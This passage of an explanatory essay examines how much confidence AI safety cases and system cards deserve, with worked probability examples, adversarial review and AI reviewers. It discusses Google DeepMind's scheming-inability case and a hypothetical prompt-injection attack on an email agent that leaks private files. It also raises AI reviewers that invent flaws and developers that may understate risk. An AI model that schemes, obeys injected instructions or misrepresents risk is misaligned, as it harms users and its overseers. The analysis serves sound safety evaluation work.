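The reader would receive a diagram rating the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence, with a short written explanation. An evaluator could add a statement that they understand the system, have looked for reasons to doubt the case, and judge that the claim holds. In the sample diagram, the calculated confidence is low. Barrett and colleagues expect a realistic case today would look like this and lead a decision-maker to ask questions.

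### Ten strong sections and a weak conclusion

Suppose a safety report has ten sections, each arguing for one subclaim. The main claim is true only if all ten subclaims are true, and a careful reader is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the reader's confidence in the main claim should be

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

So there is a 40% chance that the main claim is false, although every section looks strong.

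The subclaims in a real report probably aren't independent. In the worst case, no two of them are ever false together, so their 5% doubts add up to 50%. In the best case, they are all false together or not at all, and the total doubt is just 5%. Whatever the connection between them,

$$1-10\times 0.05 = 0.50 \;\le\; P(\text{all ten are true}) \;\le\; 0.95$$

A shared flaw weakened the evidence from the five safety tests, but here a shared assumption strengthens the main claim. Each of the ten subclaims is a way for the main claim to fail. If they all depend on the same assumption, there is really only one way.

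A reader could easily miss the problem because no single section contains it. Someone who averages their impressions of the ten sections will come away 95% confident. A team can make the same mistake if ten specialists each review one section, because all of them can honestly approve their part at 95% without anyone calculating the combined confidence. If the sections are independent, each would have to warrant about 99.5% confidence for the main claim to warrant 95%, and few readers could tell a 95% argument from a 99.5% one.

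Multiplying isn't always right, though. Google DeepMind's scheming case required only that its model lack either stealth or situational awareness. A reader who is 80% confident that the model lacks each ability should be 96% confident that it lacks at least one, if the two are independent. A main claim can also be true even if the argument for it fails. METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk from automated research for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. In such cases, the product is only a minimum for the reader's confidence.

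The calculation also makes a developer who spells out more steps seem less sure, even if the argument is better. Bloomfield and Rushby calculated the overall confidence when every claim rests on three subclaims and one supporting assumption, and everything at the bottom is 99% certain. It is 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four, when the argument rests on 256 items. The experiments on horse races and football suggest that extra detail raises people's confidence too much, but this calculation can easily lower it too much.

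### Calculations that give absurd answers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They took the inventors' own examples, changed some details, and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine methods, they found a case where the results did not make sense. The other three lacked an example they could reproduce or adapt.

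Graydon and Holloway's simplest counterexample is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument works only if the list of hazards is complete. The method's inventors had assumed 85% confidence in the list, and Graydon and Holloway changed only that number.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, original method | Confidence in safety, multiplying |
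|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.1% |

The results of the original method lie on a straight line. If $c$ is the confidence in the list, confidence in safety is

$$0.864 + 0.036\,c$$

So the list can never change the answer by more than 3.6 points. Someone almost certain that the engineers had missed a hazard would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

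The last column shows a simpler calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, which multiplies $c$ by the inventors' 90% confidence in the rest of the argument. It gives more sensible answers in the first two rows. In the third it underestimates the chance that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if its engineers overlooked something.

Another counterexample, closer to the worry about long documents, began with an argument covering 21 hazards that scored 0.801 out of 1 under one method. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence about one hazard was very bad, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.079. A formula can evidently give too little weight to one serious problem among many items, as did the auditors who wrote the longest fraud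 memos.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. People who work with safety cases also seem sceptical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

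### False precision

A poor number may do more harm than a poor description, because it looks more exact. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust it for that reason alone. Barrett and colleagues rounded the panel's estimates to avoid suggesting too much confidence, but a figure such as "71% ± 6%" is still easy to misread. The 6 points describe how much the panel's answers varied when the researchers repeated the process, and the true probability could be much further from 71%.

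*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one historical example against using numbers and one in favor. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the rocket seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

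Anthropic's "low" and "very low" leave similar room for misunderstanding. A range would reduce both problems. In the ten-section example, "between 50% and 95%" reflects the uncertainty better than "60%" if nobody knows how the subclaims are connected.

### Checking the argument first

Bloomfield and Rushby think many of the earlier methods failed because they used one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. They would do these separately. Reviewers first make a yes-or-no judgement on whether the conclusion follows and the evidence is good enough. They also look for reasons to doubt the case, and either resolve each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They calculate the argument's strength only after both steps. An argument with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list would fail the first check, so reviewers would not calculate its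 strength.

Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby would use probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for remaining doubts. Developers of a less critical system may want to save effort and need to know how much confidence they would lose by doing so. Remaining doubts can each be minor but serious in total. For instance, an automated code checker may leave warnings that people have to review by hand, and ten of these might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

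By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended multiplying confidence in the subclaims for general use, because it gives very low results and largely ignores how the argument is structured. They now choose the calculation according to how the subclaims are related. If testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim, a separate analysis leaves a 10% doubt, and the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.5%. If the subclaims cover separate parts of a problem, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average, so ten equally important sections at 95% give an overall confidence of 95%.

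Whether 95% or 60% is right depends on the question. Suppose the ten sections cover ten situations, and the reader is 95% confident that the system can cope with each. If the system will face only one of them, chosen at random, the reader should be 95% confident that it will cope. If it will face all ten, the reader should be only 60% confident that it will cope with every one, assuming the results are independent. A popular AI model will probably face every situation in its safety report, so averaging could make reviewers badly overconfident.

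An average is also easy to inflate. One subclaim at 95% and another at 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten pieces, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. This example comes from Graydon and Holloway. Bloomfield and Rushby call it contrived and reply that each smaller piece would deserve less confidence. The developer could also give the ten pieces the same total weight as the original subclaim, which would keep the average at 72.5%. But both solutions rely on the person assigning the numbers, who may well work for the developer.

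The first check has a weakness of its own, because people have to decide whether the argument is sound. The two researchers who looked for fallacies in the airspace safety case produced very different lists, so a verdict of "sound" can easily be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a formula that takes this into account. If $p$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $r_1$ the risk if it is, and $r_2$ the risk without it, the overall risk is

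$$p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader is 90% confident in the report's argument and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. This is a strong reason for authors to state even a rough level of confidence in their argument, since a reader given only the one-in-a-million figure would be far too reassured.

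It is less clear whether frontier models fit Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the AI systems they discussed were still at the less critical end for cyberattacks. That assumption would be hard to make about Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that building a case for an AI system after the fact may be infeasible, because such systems lack a design that gives people reasons to trust them. If so, many frontier safety cases would fail the first check.

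### Do reviewers judge better with a number?

Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical studies of the 12 methods, and neither tested whether stating confidence as a number helps. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed parts of arguments, and the researchers compared their judgements with the method's results. But the researchers had apparently used the same judgements to set the method up. The other study surveyed 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

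The later work doesn't fill the gap. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing their diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers, but they report no such trial. They did find that working out the estimates can improve a safety case. Similarly, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case valued the exercise more than its results. That helps the people who do the work, but it may not help a reader who sees only the final number.

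The missing experiment on short and long documents could include versions that state the authors' confidence as a number, and in some of them the number should be too high. Readers who adopt the stated number will look well calibrated whenever the authors are. The experiment should therefore test whether readers still lower their confidence when they find a flaw in a document with a stated confidence of 95%.

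A simpler test would be to give reviewers ten subclaims, each with a stated confidence of 95%, tell them the subclaims are independent and all necessary, and ask how confident they are in the main claim. The right answer is about 60%, and anything higher would be overconfident.

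## How does adversarial review test a safety document?

In an adversarial review, someone is assigned to show that a safety document's conclusion does not hold. The reviewer identifies exactly what the developer claims, lists what could go wrong, looks for weaknesses in each step of the argument, and then argues for the opposite conclusion. This method is good at exposing claims that go beyond their evidence. Looking for reasons one might be wrong also seems to reduce overconfidence, though the evidence for this comes from other kinds of judgement.

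### What the reviewer does

Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, and their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describes their method in enough detail for others to copy it.

The reviewer first clarifies the claim and its scope. "The model is safe" could refer to the trained network alone or to the network with its tools, memory and monitoring. The reviewer also needs to know who will use the system, how long the claim should hold, and what decision depends on it. The six reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

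Next, the reviewer lists ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list. Someone who has already seen a list may check its items without asking what is missing. For the same reason, team members should write separate lists before comparing them. The six reviewers thought of several routes to severe harm that didn't depend on the two abilities Google DeepMind had tested for. In one, an employee sets up a test badly and gives an AI agent a privileged account and unrestricted internet access.

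The team didn't quite follow its own advice, because all six members had read the safety case before they drew up these routes. Google DeepMind's examples of sabotage may therefore have shaped their thinking.

The reviewer then checks each step of the argument for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference between them. (Some researchers prompt language models to do this, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025).) Two of the six reviewers each took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work. They numbered every defeater to match the claim it challenged and wrote a remedy beside it where they could see one. One remedy was for Google DeepMind to either narrow its main claim to harm from scheming or add arguments about other kinds of harm.

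The next step is the counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a different team, which might notice things the first team would miss. They suggest that the critics start by inverting the developer's argument, so that each of its claims becomes something to attack and each doubt it has dealt with becomes a claim. The critics need only one strong defeater, while the developer has to answer all of them. But a team that ignores the developer's argument completely may raise objections that are irrelevant to it.

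The three counter-cases against Google DeepMind contained only arguments that the company hadn't justified its conclusion. According to one, test results alone can't support a decision to deploy, partly because the developer may change the model after testing it. An argument like this can be a good reason to delay a release, but it is not much evidence that the model is dangerous.

Finally, the reviewer records which doubts remain. Barrett and colleagues consider a safety case incomplete until its authors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. For each doubt the developer accepts, the reviewer should expect an estimate of the remaining risk and a reason for tolerating it.

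### No successes in 300 attempts

In an invented example, a developer says in its system card that hidden instructions cannot mislead its email agent. Testers hid instructions in 300 emails, and the agent obeyed none of them.

The claim is absolute, and no number of tests can show that something never happens. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

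$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.0099$$

So attacks could still succeed about 1% of the time. If the agent handles a million emails and all of them contain an attack, about 10,000 attacks could succeed. If one email in a thousand contains an attack, about 10 could. The reviewer therefore has to ask how common attacks are and how many failures the developer would accept. To show with the same confidence that no more than 10 in a million attacks succeed, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

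Suppose the developer now changes its claim to "at most 1% of attacks succeed". Reviewers can still raise defeaters against the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, calls these rebuttal, undermining and undercutting, respectively.

| Target | Defeater | A reply that would answer it |
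|---|---|---|
| The claim (rebuttal) | In an outside trial on the same version, 12 of 200 attacks succeeded | Show that the trial counted successes wrongly, or fix the agent and repeat the trial with new attacks |
| The evidence (undermining) | The automatic grader noticed only emails that the agent sent, not files it changed | Read all 300 records by hand, or measure how many known successes the grader catches |
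| The inference (undercutting) | The testers used 10 tricks, each in 30 wordings, and real attackers will use others | Let skilled attackers invent new tricks and adapt them, or limit the claim to the 10 tricks |

The outside trial is a direct challenge, because 12 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 6%. A single successful attack would have disproved the original claim that hidden instructions cannot mislead the agent, but it would be compatible with a success rate of 1%. This is one reason to settle the claim before collecting objections to it.

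If the grader catches only half of the successful attacks, the upper bound doubles to about 2%. The reviewer should also ask how the developer arrived at 300 attempts. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance 2.0* that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if earlier failures don't count. The developer should therefore state that the agent resisted 300 attempts in a row and that there were no failures outside that run. The result means something different if the testers repaired the agent whenever an attack succeeded and reported only the last 300 attempts.

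The defeater about the inference does the most damage, even if the developer reported every attempt correctly. If all 30 wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the testers really made only 10 independent attempts:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.26$$

The upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Even the 26% figure assumes that the 10 tricks are typical of what attackers will try. The bound doesn't cover tricks unlike any in the test, and attackers have a reason to look for those. For example, Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards did far worse against the browser attacks than on the Gray Swan benchmark.

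A reply to an objection can look adequate when it isn't. In an example from SCSC, engineers argue that they have identified every threat to a system because they held a structured brainstorm. A critic objects that this isn't a good approach, and in the example the engineers defeat the objection by replying that standards recommend it. But a recommended method can still miss threats, so the reply supports the choice of method more than the claim that the list is complete. The critic also finds a threat that isn't in the engineers' register. The engineers reply that it is unrealistic where the system will operate, which is a better reply because it addresses the threat itself.

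A counter-case for the email agent might be that it reads messages from strangers, can open private files, and can send them out without anyone checking. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could respond by requiring a person to approve outgoing attachments, which would make the agent safer and strengthen the safety argument.

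Even if the developer has fixed the weakness found in the outside trial and read all 300 records by hand, it can't rule out tricks that nobody has thought of yet. The safety document should still include that doubt, along with an estimate of the damage a successful attack could do and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

### Two ways to organise the doubts

Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation are two methods for organising adversarial review. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates both with the example of a newly installed electric light.

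Assurance 2.0 gives the example of an electrician who argues that a light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer raises an objection, called a defeater, that all three might work today but fail soon. The electrician replies that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. That reply doesn't cover how long the switch and wiring will last, so the claim that the light is OK counts as unsupported until the electrician addresses them too.

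Eliminative argumentation begins with the opposite claim, that the light is faulty. The electrician lists every reason it might be and rules them out one at a time. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed it into a method for safety arguments.

If the light works exactly when the bulb ($B$), switch ($S$) and wiring ($W$) all work, the two methods are logically equivalent:

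$$\neg(B\wedge S\wedge W)\;\Leftrightarrow\;\neg B\vee\neg S\vee\neg W$$

The parts don't all work if and only if at least one is faulty. Both methods also share a weakness, because an electrician who leaves the fuse off the list will miss a blown fuse either way.

In practice, the methods differ mainly in what people look for and what they see afterwards. Someone who has to refute "the light is faulty" spends the whole time thinking about faults. The doubts also make up the argument, so anyone who reads the finished case will see them. In Assurance 2.0, the doubts are more like comments on the argument, and the software can hide the resolved ones.

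Engineers disagree about whether the people who approve a system should see these resolved doubts. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Other evaluators want to know that the developer considered the opposite view. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to read the argument, write down their own doubts, and only then look at the ones the developer has already answered, so that they know which of their doubts the developer missed.

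Under either method, a failed safety argument does not show that the system is unsafe. In Assurance 2.0, a claim whose argument has failed is "unsupported" rather than false.

There is little evidence about which method works better. SCSC mentions a report by engineers who used eliminative argumentation on seven systems in the car, rail and industrial control industries. The engineers suggested that it increased confidence in a safety case, which is a mixed recommendation because a method that made people overconfident would do the same.

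### A card for each doubt

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording a defeater. They found that several published defeaters were too vague to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The form has six questions that require reviewers to explain how the system might fail. A card about the 10 tricks in the email example might look like this.

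| Question | What goes on the card | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim, the doubt and where the doubt came from | The claimed rate of at most 1% rests on only 10 tricks, according to the test records |
| Why? | The reasoning, assumptions and severity | If wordings of the same trick succeed or fail together, the rate could be 26% |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any tools they used | A security tester and a statistician |
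| When? | What sets the problem off, how often, and at what stage | After release, whenever an attacker finds a new trick |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions | Reading outside email with access to private files |
| How? | The remedy, its limits and the remaining risk | Test hundreds of new tricks, though attackers may invent more |

The card also has a version number, a date and a status, such as open or mitigated. Gohar and colleagues based the form on 16 criteria that they drew from 46 papers. One criterion is that reviewers should record challenges and replies, because a rejected objection can be as informative as an accepted one.

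The researchers tried the form on a drone and on a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They report that reviewers could understand the cards, but they leave user studies to future work. The case studies therefore show that people can fill in the form for very different systems, but not that it helps reviewers find more flaws or become better calibrated.

The drone card describes a drone that uses several sensors to avoid other aircraft, and sometimes switches back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore" when their readings conflict. The card exposes the safety case's hidden assumption that combining sensors makes detection more reliable. If the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can make the errors worse.

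But the proposed remedy only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may help with glare, but it won't fix poor calibration or radar clutter, which the card also lists as causes. The card does say that the problem is still open and some risk remains. Even so, a reader who sees every box filled in might think the remedy covers more than it does.

The status can also be misleading. The DNA card is marked "Mitigated", although its list of remaining risks includes timing errors that may add up when several circuits are connected.

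### Does opposition improve judgement?

There is some evidence that people become less overconfident when they deliberately look for reasons they might be wrong. *Thinking without knowing* (Stone, Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1980 study by Koriat and colleagues, which found that one cause of overconfidence is paying too much attention to reasons for being right.

Stone and colleagues studied how overconfidence affects behaviour. In the first study, 118 students who knew the rules of blackjack answered questions about strategy, rated their confidence, and later played the game. In the second, the researchers experimentally changed participants' confidence. Across the two studies, people with more confidence than their knowledge justified placed larger bets and made less use of hints that could have improved their play.

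If reviewers behave like blackjack players, the overconfident ones will be the least interested in a critic's objections. That would be a reason to bring in the critic before anyone drafts an approval. But a result from a card game is weak evidence about how people review safety documents.

The experiment by Peters, in which a "counterarguing" mindset made auditors more sceptical of an automated tool, is closer to safety review. But neither those auditors nor Koriat's participants had an opponent, and producing one's own objections differs from facing someone else's. SCSC warns that authors working alone can find it hard to criticise their own ideas, so an outside critic might do more good, though people may take an objection more seriously if they thought of it themselves.

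None of these experiments tested whether assigning a critic makes reviewers' confidence in a safety document more accurate. The missing experiment on short and long documents, which would already include planted flaws, could test this if researchers gave half of the reviewers a critic's objections.

A useful critic would lower reviewers' confidence much more in flawed documents than in sound ones. If confidence fell by 20 points whether or not the document had a flaw, the critic would only have made reviewers more pessimistic. The researchers should also include some critics who raise only trivial objections, because a reviewer who sees the developer answer ten of those might become more confident in a flawed document.

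### Cost, staged opposition and endless doubts

A thorough review takes a lot of work. The six reviewers of the scheming case needed about four person-months for one round, even though they had no replies from Google DeepMind to consider. A developer that releases a new model every few months may replace the model under review before the review is finished.

Recording the doubts adds to the work of a review. A defeater card has 24 fields, so the 20 doubts that the six reviewers listed would fill 480. Software could complete many of the six administrative fields on each card, but people would still have to fill in up to 360. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between completeness and practicality. The cards would also add another long document to safety documentation that is already too long. A short list of the doubts that could change the decision, with the cards as an appendix,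 would be easier to use.

An assigned critic may also hold back. An employee who has to argue against a colleague's work might choose objections that are easy to answer, and everyone else can dismiss serious objections as part of the critic's role. The six reviewers recommend naming the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. This might help a little, but it won't if the company doesn't want to hear the objections.

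Developers can manipulate the list of doubts as well. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out or misclassify defeaters, or include only convenient ones, so that the argument looks stronger than it is. Some advice on safety cases may encourage this. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in *Assurance 2.0* that confidence should be related to the number and severity of the defeaters considered and dealt with, but the number is much easier to inflate than the severity.

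Reviewers also need to know when to stop. SCSC points out that replying to a challenge often changes the argument, which leads to new challenges and further changes. One solution is to apply a fixed set of guidewords, or prompts for possible problems, to every part of the argument and stop after the last one. This gives the review a clear end, but it can miss problems that the guidewords don't cover. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters so that reviewers deal with the most significant ones first.

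It also helps to ask whether an answer could change the decision. Suppose the email agent is acceptable only if fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds. The reviewer then doesn't need to settle whether the 300 attempts support a bound of 1% or 2%, since neither is low enough. The reviewer should ask for a different test or a safeguard that works even when the agent obeys an attacker.

### How much a survived review is worth

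A document that survives an adversarial review deserves much more confidence only if the reviewers would probably have found a serious flaw. Suppose a reader is initially 50% confident that a document has no serious flaw, and that a sound document always survives. If the reviewers find 60% of serious flaws, a flawed document survives 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the reader's confidence should rise to about 71%. If the reviewers find only 10% of serious flaws, the ratio is about 1.1 and the reader's confidence should rise to only about 53%.

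A weak adversarial review and a strong one would end with the same conclusion, "no unresolved defeaters". A reader who can't tell them apart may give the weak review as much credit as the strong one.

The software can add to this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that their tool for Assurance 2.0 treats each step of an argument as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a step nobody has examined looks the same as one that several people examined and accepted. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested that software could lower confidence in any claim nobody had challenged. Readers would learn more even if the diagram simply marked who had tried to break each step, and for how long.

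An organisation could also test its reviewers by planting ten realistic flaws in a copy of an old safety case, giving it to a team that hasn't seen the original, and counting how many the team finds. Ten flaws would give only a rough estimate, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones. But a team that found only one of the ten would have little reason to be reassured if it found nothing wrong with the next document.

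## What changes when AI systems write or review the documents?

AI systems make safety documents easier to write, so length and polish are now weaker evidence that a developer took care. AI systems also make the documents easier to check. In tests, AI reviewers found many real weaknesses in safety arguments, but they invented others, and they were better at giving detailed criticism than useful criticism. The models in those tests are now well out of date. The best recent evidence is Claude Mythos 5's August 2026 review of a draft by its own developer, Anthropic.

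### Cheaper pages

Engineers can spend several months on a large safety case, according to *LLMs as Judges*. Language models can shorten that work. *SmartGSN* (2024) presents an online tool that partly automates work on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The tool's makers had already used language models to generate assurance cases from templates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer has a 90% chance of publishing a long, polished document and a careless one has a 30% chance, because the work is tedious. A reader who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should be 75% confident that it is careful after seeing such a document. If AI then raises the careless developer's chance to 85%, the same document justifies only 51% confidence. A reader who doesn't adjust will be overconfident by 24 points.

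Criticism has become easier to produce too. In January 2026, a personal website published a critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the critique, which came with a warning that its findings were "not guarantees of factual accuracy". A long list of AI-written objections is therefore also weak evidence that a document is bad, unless someone has checked them.

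An AI-written safety case can contain the right pieces but connect them wrongly. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human-written ones for the same kinds of system. It concluded that GPT-4o reproduced the content more reliably than the structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's links between claims and evidence scored only 0.18 for agreement with the human ones in one collection and 0.50 in another. These are poor scores, because the links are what make a safety case an argument. But the original AI-written cases contained only the text of each element, and GPT-4o added the links in a separate step, so a model that writes the whole argument at once might do better.

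The researchers trained software to distinguish AI-written cases from human-written ones. The best versions were right about 97% of the time, but always guessing "AI" would have been right 85% of the time, because 61 of the 72 test cases were AI-written. Most of the human-written cases in the full collection concerned drones and used a different format from the AI-written ones. The software may partly have learned to recognise the format, so regulators shouldn't rely on it to catch AI-written documents.

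### What Anthropic has handed to AI

Anthropic already uses AI for some of the analysis behind its safety claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large example from the August Risk Report. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

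Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk.

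No team of people could have read all 133 million exchanges, but staff can't tell from the 92 transcripts they read how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a few hundred unflagged exchanges wouldn't help much either. If staff read 300 of them at random and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be 1%, or more than a million exchanges. A better test would be to take red-teaming conversations known to include questions about biological weapons and count how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

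It is much less clear how much of the prose in safety documents comes from AI. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, so staff have probably used it for a system card at least once, but that is a guess.

### Worse before better?

System cards may get worse for a while as AI improves. Staff won't rely on AI systems that are obviously bad at writing cards, and relying on very good ones will be fine. The danger is the period in between, when the drafts are just good enough that busy staff stop checking them.

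Suppose staff catch 90% of the errors in anything they check. A poor AI draft has 30 errors, so they check all of it and 3 errors survive. A better draft has 10, so they check only a fifth of it and about 8 survive. An excellent draft has 2, so they publish it unchecked and both survive. The second draft leads to the card with the most errors, even though it started with fewer than the first. Staff would have to check nearly 80% of it to get down to 3 errors.

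Faster development could add to the problem. Developers may run more of their tests on earlier versions of a model, and outsiders may have less time to examine a card before the risks it describes become real. More of the card's argument may also depend on technical secrets. If the risks grow, a developer that still wants to call them low will have to be more misleading. It will also have a stronger motive to mislead, because a candid card might lead a government to slow the developer down. Even the developer's staff might then believe the reassuring version.

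AI systems could also improve the cards. They can repeat experiments, rerun them with one part changed, and read far more transcripts than people can. They could also check routine facts. In April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from its card for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication because the words had come from Claude Opus 4.6. An AI with access to the original records could presumably have caught the error.

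Developers may also put more effort into the cards as more people depend on them, and critics will have better tools. Mowshowitz has already used Claude Opus 4.8 to ask questions about the Fable 5 card and Fable 5 to help draft the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's risk reports show little sign of decline so far. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of them at first, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the 186-page August edition revealed a lot of information that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. But this evidence comes from only one company, and the worry about incentives mostly concerns a time when the risks are greater than in August.

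### How AI reviewers did in tests

The first test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024), asked GPT-3.5, already old at the time, to find defeaters in two assurance cases. One covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a small drone's battery. The model received one claim at a time and no other information about either system.

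GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had listed, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. For the drone, it also suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts hadn't listed. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen.

Many of the defeaters GPT-3.5 missed were doubts about an assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal, but GPT-3.5 didn't generate that question. If newer models share this weakness, it could be serious for system cards, because their crucial assumption is often that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

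The match rate also makes GPT-3.5 look better than it was, because the model could list any number of doubts. Some were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints, and the researchers didn't report what share were worthless. Reviewers who have to sort through 50 objections to find five good ones may save less time than they would expect from the match rate.

*LLMs as Judges* tested four newer models in 2025, this time on whole arguments. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 960 reviews of four assurance cases, including one for a medical infusion pump. Some prompts were short, while others set out the steps of a review and included a worked example. One of the researchers graded every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The grades below are for one part of the review, the search for defeaters.

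| Model | Informative, short prompt | Informative, detailed prompt | Useful, short prompt | Useful, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.65 | 1.30 | 4.55 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.85 | 1.20 | 4.15 | 3.55 |

("Informative" means that the model explained its points concretely. "Useful" means that they would help the people writing the case.)

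Detailed prompts raised the reviews' informativeness by about 1.9 points on average, to an almost perfect score, but raised their usefulness by only about 0.7. Someone who judged the reviews by how specific they were would have overrated them.

The review of the infusion pump shows that AI models can find real gaps in a safety case but also report false ones. Two claims in the safety case had mistakenly been given the same label. One said that the pump's makers had dealt with the danger of giving a patient too much of a drug, and nothing in the safety case supported it. DeepSeek-R1 caught this and suggested what evidence to add. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught it too, but also reported that the second claim, about giving too little, had no support, when it had plenty.

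All four models sometimes invented things, such as parts of an argument that didn't exist. They also criticised supporting documents they hadn't seen, which is a problem for anyone who gives an AI only the public version of a system card. With short prompts, three of the four sometimes gave advice too generic to act on.

The models also rated the quality of each case, but they agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict, so a good rating from one model was not much evidence that a case was good. Without an agreed list of flaws, nobody can say what share of the flaws the models found, and another grader might have scored the reviews differently.

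### Twenty-four minutes with Mythos 5

Current models are far more capable than these, and Anthropic has given one of them much better access. For the August Risk Report, Anthropic let an instance of Claude Mythos 5 search the company's internal Slack channels, documents and code. It then asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

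Mythos 5 began by noting that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized the repeated failure of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and the leak of some tests into the training data. Its third criticism was that Anthropic had completely blacked out an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, instead of publishing a less specific account.

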